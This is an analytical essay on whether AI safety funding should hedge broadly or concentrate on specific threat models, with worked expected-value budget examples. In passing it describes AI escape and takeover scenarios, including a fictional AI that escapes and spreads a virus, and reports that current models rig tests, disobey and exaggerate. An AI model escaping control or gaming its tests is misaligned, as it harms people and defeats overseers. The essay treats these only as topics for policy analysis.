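# Whether AI safety planning should hedge broadly or concentrate on best-guess threat models

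## The choice between broad and targeted planning

AI safety planning means deciding which protections against harm from artificial intelligence to fund, and in what order. These protections include technical research on AI systems, tests before release, law, and preparation for accidents and attacks. The most severe harms are catastrophes, such as millions of deaths or the breakdown of political order across the world. People working to prevent catastrophes have limited money and few trained staff, and they disagree about how to use them. Some would put nearly everything into preventing the disaster scenario that looks most probable. Others doubt that anyone can identify that scenario, and would rather spread the effort or build capacities that help whatever happens.

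### Threat models

A threat model specifies how AI could lead to catastrophe, including who or what acts, the steps involved, and the resulting harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides a threat model into five stages. Someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harmful event follows, and that event leads to wider damage. In the paper's running example, a criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's systems by having a language model write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients. He sells what he finds to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

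Writing the stages down is useful in practice because somebody could intervene at each one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on safeguards for highly capable AI, threat modelling aims to describe realistically the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each. Planners can then judge which safeguards would work best and how strong they need to be.

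In cybersecurity, the threat in a threat model is a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the term similarly, describing threat models as ways to anticipate how attackers might use AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers to speak of risk pathways because some AI catastrophes need no attacker. A broader sense of "threat model" that includes these catastrophes is more useful for comparing budgets, since the narrow sense would exclude some of the dangers people most want to spend money on.

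Four classes of threat model come up again and again:

- In an AI-assisted biological attack, a person or group makes and releases a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help.
- In an AI-enabled cyberattack, attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws in the software on which hospitals, power grids or banks depend.
- In a loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and nobody has a clear way of regaining it.
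- In a concentration of power, one country, company or small group turns a lead in AI into lasting dominance over everyone else.

This list is a convention. Chin looked at how other authors divide up catastrophic AI risks and found the categories "fairly subjective". His own six-entry list separates sudden from gradual loss of control and adds environmental and geopolitical risk, but has no separate entry for concentration of power. Concentration of power is also harder to picture as an attack. *How to make the future better* describes a country or company that uses a temporary technological lead to seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, then outgrows its rivals without military action.

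A class of threats is much broader than a single threat model. Chin's outline of the biological case runs from a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities) to an event (the release of an agent) to a consequence (mass injury and death), and many different scenarios fit it. Someone who proposes to "concentrate on biology" may mean the whole class or just one scenario, such as novices ordering synthetic DNA by post. Concentrating on one scenario is a far riskier bet, and people who argue about concentration do not always say which they mean.

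### Targeted, split and generic strategies

A targeted strategy puts most resources into the one or few threat models that planners judge most probable or most worth preventing. People usually call the alternative "hedging", which covers two different policies. A split strategy divides resources among several named threat models and gives each its own defence. A generic strategy builds capacities meant to help against many threats, including ones nobody has listed.

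Suppose a foundation has $30 million to give away. Under a targeted plan, it spends everything on reducing the risk of biological attack. It funds screening of commercial DNA orders, studies of how much AI models add to an attacker's abilities, and filters that keep weapons-relevant material out of training data. Under a split plan, it gives $10 million each to DNA screening, faster repair of software flaws in critical infrastructure, and safety tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Under a generic plan, it funds quick, broad screening of new models for unknown risks, a shared system for reporting serious incidents, and a standing team to respond to them. Most of the projects in this example appear among the priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

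If the attacker uses mail-order DNA, the targeted plan has put $30 million into the relevant defence and the split plan has put in $10 million. The generic plan may offer little more than a quicker response once people have started to fall ill. If the catastrophe instead arrives by an unlisted pathway, one that no current threat model describes, the targeted and split plans help only by luck. The generic plan may have a better chance of helping, depending on whether a reporting system and a response team are useful against something nobody pictured when they were set up. Splitting also covers only the threats a planner chooses to fund, which can leave out known ones. Here the split plan spends nothing on concentration of power, although that threat was on the list.

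Much generic spending goes to resilience, a society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from harm that prevention did not stop. The Singapore Consensus made resilience a fourth pillar of its 2026 agenda, beside risk assessment, safe development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Definitions of resilience vary. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and transformation, which may replace it with something better suited to the new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues lean towards transformation and define resilience as the capacity to adapt.

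Resilience and generic spending overlap but are not the same. A vaccine stockpile builds resilience only against biological threats. Spare capacity in the power grid and plans for rapid repair, which Bernardi and colleagues list as remedies for cyberterrorism, would be about as useful if a storm or a malfunctioning AI system had caused the outage. Measures that act late in the causal chain tend to depend less on how the chain began. They still depend on it somewhat, and even general preparation starts from a guess about what to prepare for. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, for example, chooses what to measure partly by working out which causal chains might lead to a shock.

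The case for hedging rests largely on deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. A car insurer does not face deep uncertainty, because he knows the accident rate even though he cannot say who will crash. An AI planner may lack all three. Experts dispute whether more capable systems would resist correction (the model), how likely a disaster is (the probabilities), and how to weigh a small chance of human extinction against a larger chance of a less permanent disaster (the values). Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under such conditions prediction-based methods can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

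Some AI threats are more deeply uncertain than others. Criminals and states already use AI in cyberattacks, so analysts have cases to study. For loss of control, they rely much more on theory and laboratory experiments. A planner could reasonably make targeted plans for AI cyberattacks and hedge broadly against loss of control.

### Beckstead's distinction, and paths versus steps

The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced the contrast between broad and targeted attempts to shape the future, in a discussion much wider than AI. His doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that the very long-run effects of our actions matter most from a global perspective. Broad attempts to influence the long run, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee, while targeted attempts, such as stopping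 an asteroid from hitting the Earth, aim at a specific effect. He described a spectrum between them and put "Teach our children to be good stewards of the future" somewhere in the middle.

Beckstead wrote that nobody knew whether broad or targeted approaches were better, but he thought the answer might depend on the goal. For existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, he found it reasonable to ask which specific dangers are largest and how to reduce them. For smaller lasting improvements, he thought there were too many possibilities for specific guesses to be of much use, and he expected the promising approaches to be indirect, such as improving science or political systems.

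In a talk that summer, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) described the choice differently, as one between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of possible challenges. This is much closer to the dispute about AI than the dissertation's distinction is. On the dissertation's spectrum, a team that responds to AI incidents is already fairly targeted, since it deals with the failures of a single technology. So arguments for broad work in the dissertation's sense, including the thought experiments about what a planner in 1500 or 1800 should have done, support schools and scientific institutions at least as much as they support generic AI safety. Applying them to a choice within AI safety requires a separate argument.

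"Broad" has several meanings in this debate. In 2015 Robert Wiblin's post *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* listed six, including the length of the path from action to result, the number of such paths, and the number of possible futures in which a path works. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*, used "broad" and "narrow" for interventions with many or few causal paths, and "indirect" and "direct" for those with long or short ones. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives promoting peace as a broad example, because it can reduce the risk of catastrophe along countless paths, each with many steps. Its narrow example is bed nets, which save lives along one path with three steps (distribution, installation and protection).

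A plan's chance of success depends on both the number of steps it requires and the number of separate paths to its goal. If each step has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, a two-step path works 64% of the time (0.8²) and a five-step path works 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Three separate five-step paths, any one of which would be enough, give a 70% chance of success (1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)³). A long plan with several paths can therefore beat a short plan with one. The advantage shrinks if the paths share a step. If every path depends on a law that has a 30% chance of passing, the plan's chance of success cannot exceed 30%, however many paths follow. Wiblin thought that most real plans combine broad and narrow stretches in roughly this way. He also noted that a narrow plan can make up for its odds with greater "force", meaning a very large effect if it succeeds.

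DNA screening is direct and narrow, because software flags an order and the supplier refuses it. Research on a single technical question about AI looks indirect and narrow, because it helps only if the research succeeds, the result holds for later models, a laboratory adopts it, and the problem it solves is the one that matters. Cotton-Barratt was "particularly suspicious" of this combination because one mistake at any stage can make the whole plan fail. He wanted a higher standard of proof for direct, narrow plans, but for the less damning reason that evidence about them is easier to get.

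Targeted and generic strategies differ in Wiblin's other variable, the number of futures in which a plan works, and neither count quite captures that difference. A foundation that attacks the biological threat with screening, data filters and vaccines has several paths to impact, but they all work in the same future. An incident-response team may have a single path to impact and be useful in dozens of futures.

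### Three disputed questions

Planners can concentrate on one threat model without being certain that it is the right one. Someone who gives one model a 40% chance of being the one that matters, and ten others 6% each, has a decent reason to concentrate on the first, provided a good defence against it exists. The case for generic capacity is stronger if every named threat is unlikely and unlisted pathways hold much of the remaining probability. People who agree that forecasts are poor may still disagree about whether to split resources among the named threats or spend them on generic capacity, because they disagree about how much danger the list leaves out.

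The most probable threat may already have the most funding. Additional money can then do more good on a less probable threat that is more neglected, meaning that others spend less on it.

Whether spreading effort wastes it depends partly on the size of the budget. Returns usually diminish because a sensible funder supports the best projects first, and this favours moving some money elsewhere. But teams and programmes also have a critical mass, the smallest size at which they become productive. Spreading money below that level causes dilution, meaning many efforts that are each too small to achieve much. Both effects can occur in one field at different scales. Splitting $30 million three ways might pay for three working teams, while splitting $300,000 three ways may pay for only three people, each without a colleague to check their work.

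### Who has to choose

Beckstead made his claim about priorities for the world in general, and warned that what is best for a particular individual could vary much more. The same caution applies to AI safety, where the people choosing between broad and targeted planning have different tools and very different budgets.

Laboratories' safety rules typically rest on capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which access to a model would significantly increase somebody's ability to do severe harm. Such a threshold is hard to set without a particular harm in mind, which pushes laboratories towards planning for named threats. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts three areas as matters of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*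 calls thresholds feasible for current and near-future models, but finds it difficult to anticipate the right safeguards for capabilities far beyond those of such models.

Governments run or regulate the hospitals, grids and emergency services that resilience depends on, and the public will hold them to account for a disaster whether or not anyone had anticipated it. Governments also have less and less reason to rely on controlling who develops AI capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As more organisations become able to build a given capability, protection depends more on defences that work after it has been built.

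A funder's grants add to what others already fund. If the rest of the field has neglected one threat, a small funder may do best to spend its whole budget on that threat, which makes the field's overall spending more evenly split. A funder that supplies a large share of the field's money cannot reason this way, because its own allocation is close to the field's overall allocation.

Individual researchers are the least able to hedge, because few people could divide a career between virology, software security and machine learning without doing all of them badly. So researchers specialise, and any hedging happens across the field, when different people choose different specialties. Nobody has to coordinate those choices, so if everyone follows the same best guess, they may all end up working on the same threat model.

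## Published arguments for each strategy

### Generic capacity

Writers who favour generic capacity usually begin by arguing that controls on AI developers are weak. One reason is that training costs are falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 took. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove its safeguards, and the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. Controls also hurt legitimate users, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to people who fight disease.

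They propose adaptation instead, which takes the AI capability as given and reduces the harm that follows from it. Adaptation can mean avoidance, defence or remedy, which they illustrate with spear-phishing. For avoidance, a company can hide its employees' names and contact details, which makes convincing messages harder to write. For defence against messages that are sent anyway, it can train staff to spot them and let very few people open the most sensitive files. Remedies reduce the harm if the thief still gets in. The company may have planted misleading documents on its servers, and the government can give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign buyer, who often needs their know-how to use the stolen information.

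Bernardi and colleagues recommend choosing such measures through a three-step cycle. A society assesses a risk, assesses the possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work, which starts the cycle again.

The cycle is only partly generic, because it too begins with a threat model, and many of the resulting measures fit only the threat that prompted them. Phishing training, for example, won't help a hospital in a power cut. The generic part is the capacity to run the cycle, which includes incident reporting, outside testing of models, and officials who understand the results. This capacity helps against an unlisted pathway only if somebody notices the pathway and completes a cycle before the damage becomes permanent. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may move too fast for this, and that some harms may be irreversible. Their remedies also look weakest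 against loss of control. They suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies step in against companies, but this assumes that the agencies still have more power than the AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and make resilience the main answer to catastrophic risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with earlier technologies that took a long time to change society, and argued against drastic measures premised on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their economics but not their view of risk. He argued that AI acquires dangerous abilities which its own developers do not foresee, and that this could justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answered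 him in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have had some success limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only months. Keeping dangerous AI from most people therefore depends on a single barrier, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could remove it. Resilience spreads defences across society, so no single failure removes them all.

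Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The history shows that defenders can gain the advantage when they have the same tools and enough time. It is weaker evidence about biology, because human bodies can't be patched as quickly as software.

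For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI, but they don't protect power grids or hospital computers, which need their own defenses, such as bug bounties for hospitals. Much of what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience is in practice a split strategy, carried out by society at large instead of by AI companies.

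The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, in a loop that ends with systems able to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. It also thinks they focus on the wrong users. Hospitals may take decades to adopt an official AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, but a study the group cites found 76% of doctors already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most to the group's forecast are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

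The point about adoption barely weakens the case for resilience, because Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker need not wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. The prediction of self-improvement is a stronger objection, because a hospital that has hardened its software against this year's open-weight models has little protection from a system that has spent months redesigning itself.

Resilience can also appeal to people who reject the "normal technology" premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, grants that the policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal, it argues, slowing down defence while adversaries speed up attack is even more dangerous.

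Resilience is also hard to build in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan say it needs legislation, money, early-warning systems and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing any of these well. One commenter on the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter thought temporary limits on access might be necessary quite soon. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they accept that restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. They differ from Thompson mainly in how much lasting protection they expect restrictions to give.

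RAND researchers reach similar advice from uncertainty about dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask how to prepare for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as systems that match or beat humans at most economically valuable work. They separate policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules, from investments that pay off whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples for government are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of capability trends, and forums for international coordination. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

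Sarma and colleagues also set out the main objection, which is opportunity cost. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems, and a planner who points to a large enough catastrophe can defend almost any precaution. They answer that decision-makers should look for actions with value in every scenario. This helps, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. An investment that returns 3 in every scenario does worse on average than one that returns 10 with a 40% chance and otherwise nothing. Their scenarios also differ mainly in when AGI arrives and by what technical route, so a good testing team could be useful in all of them and still test for the wrong kind of disaster.

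*Radical Optionality*, an essay from the legal research group LawAI, makes a related case for keeping options open. It assumes that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that the risks are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will eventually be needed. If those assumptions hold, there is good reason to want competent institutions in place before anyone knows exactly what they will have to do.

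In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND analyst Brian Jackson (2026) offers national governments a more self-interested reason to invest. He expects frequent AI accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly connected systems fail in ways nobody can foresee. His remedies are more generic than Narayanan and Kapoor's, and none requires a guess about who or what caused the failure. He wants operators to keep a way of running infrastructure without AI, limit how fast AI agents can act and what they can reach, and be able to find out quickly what went wrong.

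Jackson argues that a country which reaches advanced AI second, but handles accidents slightly better, can overtake the leader. In his illustration, the latecomer suffers 5% less damage. The result depends heavily on how large the damage is. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader suffers damage of 95, the leader nets 5 a year, while the latecomer, with damage of 90.25, nets 9.75. A latecomer who starts five years behind then catches up about ten years after the leader's start. If the leader's damage is only 50, the two net 50 and 52.5, and catching up takes 105 years. The competitive argument is therefore strong only when AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more, and Jackson says that resilience matters less in the favourable scenarios. His four scenarios also stop short of human extinction, after which no country could overtake another.

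### Targeted strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stark case for concentrating on one danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to differ from the intended ones, a mismatch called misalignment. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would have both reason and ability to take resources that humans need. A safety method that works on systems too weak to overpower humans may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody could learn from that failure. They therefore want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

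If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most other spending hardly matters. DNA screening might close one route, but a superintelligence would look for another. Their book includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes, spreads a virus, and gains computing power and physical resources from humans desperate for a cure. The story illustrates one possible route, but their argument does not depend on it. They target the cause of the danger without predicting the means, so their position is quite different from a bet on a specific biological or cyber scenario.

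Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, answered them in July 2026 in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He finds the Sable story less realistic than *AI 2027*, in which each generation of AI helps build the next and misalignment grows along the way. But he thinks even this gradual version has become less likely. Current models cheat, disobey and exaggerate, but their failures usually relate to the task. A model asked to fix a program may rig the tests, but it does not pretend to fix the program while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". If misalignment stays bounded, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, because two systems with different instructions will not collude in a hidden project.

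Barak argues that weakness is not what keeps current models from scheming. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could evidently carry out a long plan. But he says that he has not defined bounded misalignment precisely or justified the claim that it is the main kind in today's models, and he cannot rule out that scheming will emerge later. His evidence also comes from systems that humans can still correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that these are a good guide to the systems their claim is about, which humans cannot correct. Better evidence about today's models would narrow that disagreement but not end it.

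*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, sorts severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and addresses only the first two. The researchers expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault, and the researchers think these call for institutions and rules that no developer can supply alone. They also assume that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps, which would let them work on foreseeable capabilities now and return to stronger systems later.

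DeepMind's paper leaves out structural risk, which is a sensible division of labour because a laboratory has direct control over its models and very little over international politics. But the paper's scope is not a ranking of dangers for the whole field. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up. In his sketch, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models, China starts a secret programme in response, and one side eventually strikes first. Nearly all of this falls under structural risk, so if he is right, structural risk is the largest category.

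Barak wants restrictions on AI to stay "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" because a defence against one threat can increase another. Limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies may stop some terrorists, but it also gives a small group a large advantage over everyone else. Most budget comparisons assume that the benefits of different defences add up, which doesn't hold when one defence makes another threat worse.

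Barak is less cautious about constructive work. He recommends alignment research, stronger cyber and biological defences, better laws against AI-assisted surveillance, and strong AI for oversight bodies. His approach is therefore targeted for restrictions and fairly generic for almost everything else. This combination has a lot to recommend it, because a badly chosen research grant mostly wastes money, while the wrong restriction takes something away from people who did nothing wrong.

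Barak's requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend. In criticizing Narayanan and Kapoor, members of the AI Futures Project reject labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The same objection applies to Barak's requirement. He expects tests for scheming to become harder as models grow stronger and more aware of their situation. His rule would then permit the least restriction when testers know least about what a model might do.

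### Split strategies

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made an early argument for hedging in her 2017 blog post *Portfolio approach to AI safety research*. She pointed out that nobody knew how advanced AI would work, and recommended that different teams start from different assumptions. One team might assume that future systems will resemble present ones, so lessons from today's failures will carry over. Another might assume that they will not, and study more abstract questions about intelligent agents. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but the whole field would be less likely to rely on a wrong assumption.

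Krakovna's argument is about dividing research effort among different guesses about how AI would work, mostly within the study of misalignment. It applies only partly to a funder choosing between work on misalignment and work on biological attacks. In both cases, spreading effort reduces the risk that all the work rests on one mistaken assumption. But teams studying the same problem can also share methods and staff, which a virologist and a researcher studying deceptive language models can do much less.

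Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust such portfolios in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He thought that almost everyone in AI safety had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish, and that hardly anyone was working on the lethal ones. On that view, twenty research directions may all avoid the same lethal problems. Krakovna's argument requires the assumptions to be really different, and counting projects or job titles won't show whether they are.

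Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the case for covering several threats in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly. Besides AI takeover, they list new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, competition for resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

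MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if alignment is solved first, people can leave some challenges until well-behaved superintelligent AI can advise on them. But they argue that other challenges will come too early, or that the important choices will already be hard to undo by the time such help exists. Even perfectly obedient AI would not protect people if it obeyed a would-be dictator. Planners with a split portfolio can therefore select problems to work on now by whether their deadlines fall before reliable AI advice is likely to arrive.

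How much to diversify depends mainly on how likely misalignment is to end in disaster. Suppose that risk is 20%, and that if humanity avoids it, there is a further 20% risk of permanent dictatorship. The overall chance of dictatorship is then 16% (0.8 × 0.2), which is nearly as large as the risk from misalignment and too large to ignore. If the risk from misalignment is 95%, the overall chance of dictatorship falls to 1% (0.05 × 0.2). Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk from misalignment close to 95%, and anyone who agrees would almost certainly concentrate on it. Most people who favour a split portfolio do not share that estimate.

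### Disputed facts and disputed methods

Some of these disagreements would shrink if people agreed on the facts. The most famous factual dispute is over timelines, though they favour neither side as clearly as people tend to assume. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the heads of some AI laboratories are right, and AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. Such short timelines are a reason to prefer quick measures to slow ones. A standing response team is generic and might take months to set up, while a new theory of alignment is targeted and might take decades.

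Warning time matters more, because generic capacity is most valuable when a first, survivable incident gives people the chance to use it. Barak expects signs of trouble before a loss of control, and the plans of DeepMind's researchers depend on fairly gradual progress. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come without a survivable one first. A warning also helps only if people act on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for rethinking policy, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own. They add that AI has already passed milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, without any dramatic change in policy.

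Barak thinks that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but he is much less sure about biological weapons. He also notes that a far more intelligent player can predict an opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent does not know exist, which he finds reassuring provided that responsible actors control most of the world's computing power. If the opponent is the AI itself, the same reasoning favours the attacker, and resilience built against human criminals loses much of its value. Evidence from bug-finding tools cannot settle that case, because none of those tools was acting as an opponent.

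Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, without trying to assign probabilities to the alternatives. Barak assumes that things have gone very badly and asks how that might have happened. Someone could fully accept the median forecast and still spend most of a safety budget on the unlikely futures in which it is wrong, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire buys insurance.

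Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for measures that act on anticipated harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal democratic procedure. Sarma and colleagues think that waiting for experts to agree is unworkable, because experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question. These positions conflict over requiring a licence before any new model is released. They hardly conflict over funding a government testing team, which would restrict no one. A planner can therefore demand strong evidence before restricting anyone and much weaker evidence before funding preparation, without deciding whose forecast is right.

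## Expected-value models of how to divide a budget

Many of these disagreements are about quantities, which an expected-value model combines in one calculation. It multiplies what a strategy would achieve in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adds up the results. The probabilities are inputs, and researchers differ widely on them, but the calculation gives the probability above which concentrating has a higher expected value than hedging.

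### A payoff table

Suppose a funder must put its whole budget into one strategy, and one of three futures will occur: threat A, threat B or an unlisted pathway. The payoffs below are illustrative and are measured in points of harm averted.

| Strategy | Threat A arrives | Threat B arrives | An unlisted pathway arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B-only | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Generic | 25 | 25 | 25 |

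If A has a probability of 50%, B 30% and the unlisted pathway 20%, A-only averts 30 points on average (0.5 × 60), B-only 18 and generic 25, so the funder should concentrate on A. If the probabilities are 35%, 25% and 40%, A-only averts 21 and B-only 15, while generic still averts 25 and is the best option.

The generic strategy averts 25 points whatever happens, and A-only averts, on average, 60 points times the probability of A. They avert the same amount when that probability is 25/60, or about 42%, and above that A-only is best. If neither A nor B reaches 42%, generic is best, and the funder doesn't need to know how the remaining risk divides between B and unlisted pathways.

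For any payoffs of this shape, a generic measure matches a targeted one when its effectiveness equals the targeted measure's effectiveness multiplied by the best guess's share of the risk. If the best guess holds 20% of the risk, a generic measure has to avert only 12 points to match a targeted measure that averts 60. If it holds 90%, the generic measure has to avert 54. This explains much of why the two camps fail to understand each other. Someone who spreads probability over many threats requires very little of generic work, while someone with one dominant fear requires more than almost any generic measure could achieve.

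The rule assumes that the generic strategy works equally well in every future and that targeted work achieves nothing outside its own future. Either assumption may not hold for a real budget. If the generic strategy's payoff against the unlisted pathway is 5 instead of 25, then with probabilities of 35%, 25% and 40% it averts only 17 points on average, and A-only does better with 21. People hired to test models for one danger can also often test for another. If A-only also averts 10 points under threat B and 5 under the unlisted pathway, its average rises to 25.5, just ahead of the original generic strategy. Small changes in these payoffs can reverse the result, and payoffs against unlisted pathways are the hardest to estimate.

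The table has no row for a split strategy. If results are proportional to spending, putting half the budget on A and half on B would avert 30 points under either threat and none under the unlisted pathway. The expected value of this split is the average of A-only and B-only, so it can never beat the better of the two. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it averts 24 points, against 30 for A-only. Splitting does reduce the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 20%, which matters to a planner who wants to limit regret. A planner who maximises expected value would need another reason to split, such as diminishing returns.

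### Diminishing returns

Half a budget usually achieves more than half of what the full budget would. If half the budget averts 42 of the 60 points in the same example, the split strategy averts 33.6 on average (0.8 × 42), more than either A-only or generic.

How widely to split a budget depends on how quickly returns fall. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* works this out for research problems. It assumes each problem has a spending threshold, below which money achieves nothing and above which the problem is solved. Nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten, so it is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Each doubling of total spending then adds the same chance of success. If the threshold lies somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion, every doubling in that range adds about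 7.5 percentage points, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

The model suits alignment research because nobody knows how difficult that research will be. It is less suited to repairing hospital software, a familiar and often repeated task whose cost engineers can estimate. Whole fields sometimes show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States rose roughly linearly while the resources spent developing them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though other causes may have contributed.

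With logarithmic returns, the best budget gives each threat a share of the money equal to its share of the probability. Let pᵢ be the probability of threat i and xᵢ the money spent on it. The funder wants to maximise the sum of pᵢ × log(xᵢ), and the next dollar on threat i adds pᵢ/xᵢ. If that figure is higher for one threat than for another, moving a dollar from the second to the first raises the total. The total is therefore highest when pᵢ/xᵢ is the same for every threat, so spending must be proportional to probability. A foundation with $30 million and three threats at 50%, 30% and 20% would spend $15 million, $9 million and $6 million.

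The philosopher Toby Ord calls this rule the Principle of Proportionality in *The Precipice* (2020). It describes the ideal division of the world's resources among risks that are equally tractable, meaning equally responsive to effort, or whose tractability nobody can compare. *A critique of The Precipice*, a 2022 essay, objects that Ord gives no proof and that the source he credits stated the rule only as a conjecture. This isn't a serious problem, since the proof is short if we assume logarithmic returns. The essay's stronger objection is that some risks obviously differ in tractability. Scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and most of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has a precise account of how misaligned AI would cause a disaster.

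When threats differ in tractability, each threat's share of the budget becomes proportional to its probability times its tractability. Suppose the foundation's 50% threat is loss of control, its 30% threat is a biological attack, and effort against the biological attack is twice as productive. The biological threat then gets $13.8 million and loss of control gets $11.5 million, even though loss of control is more likely.

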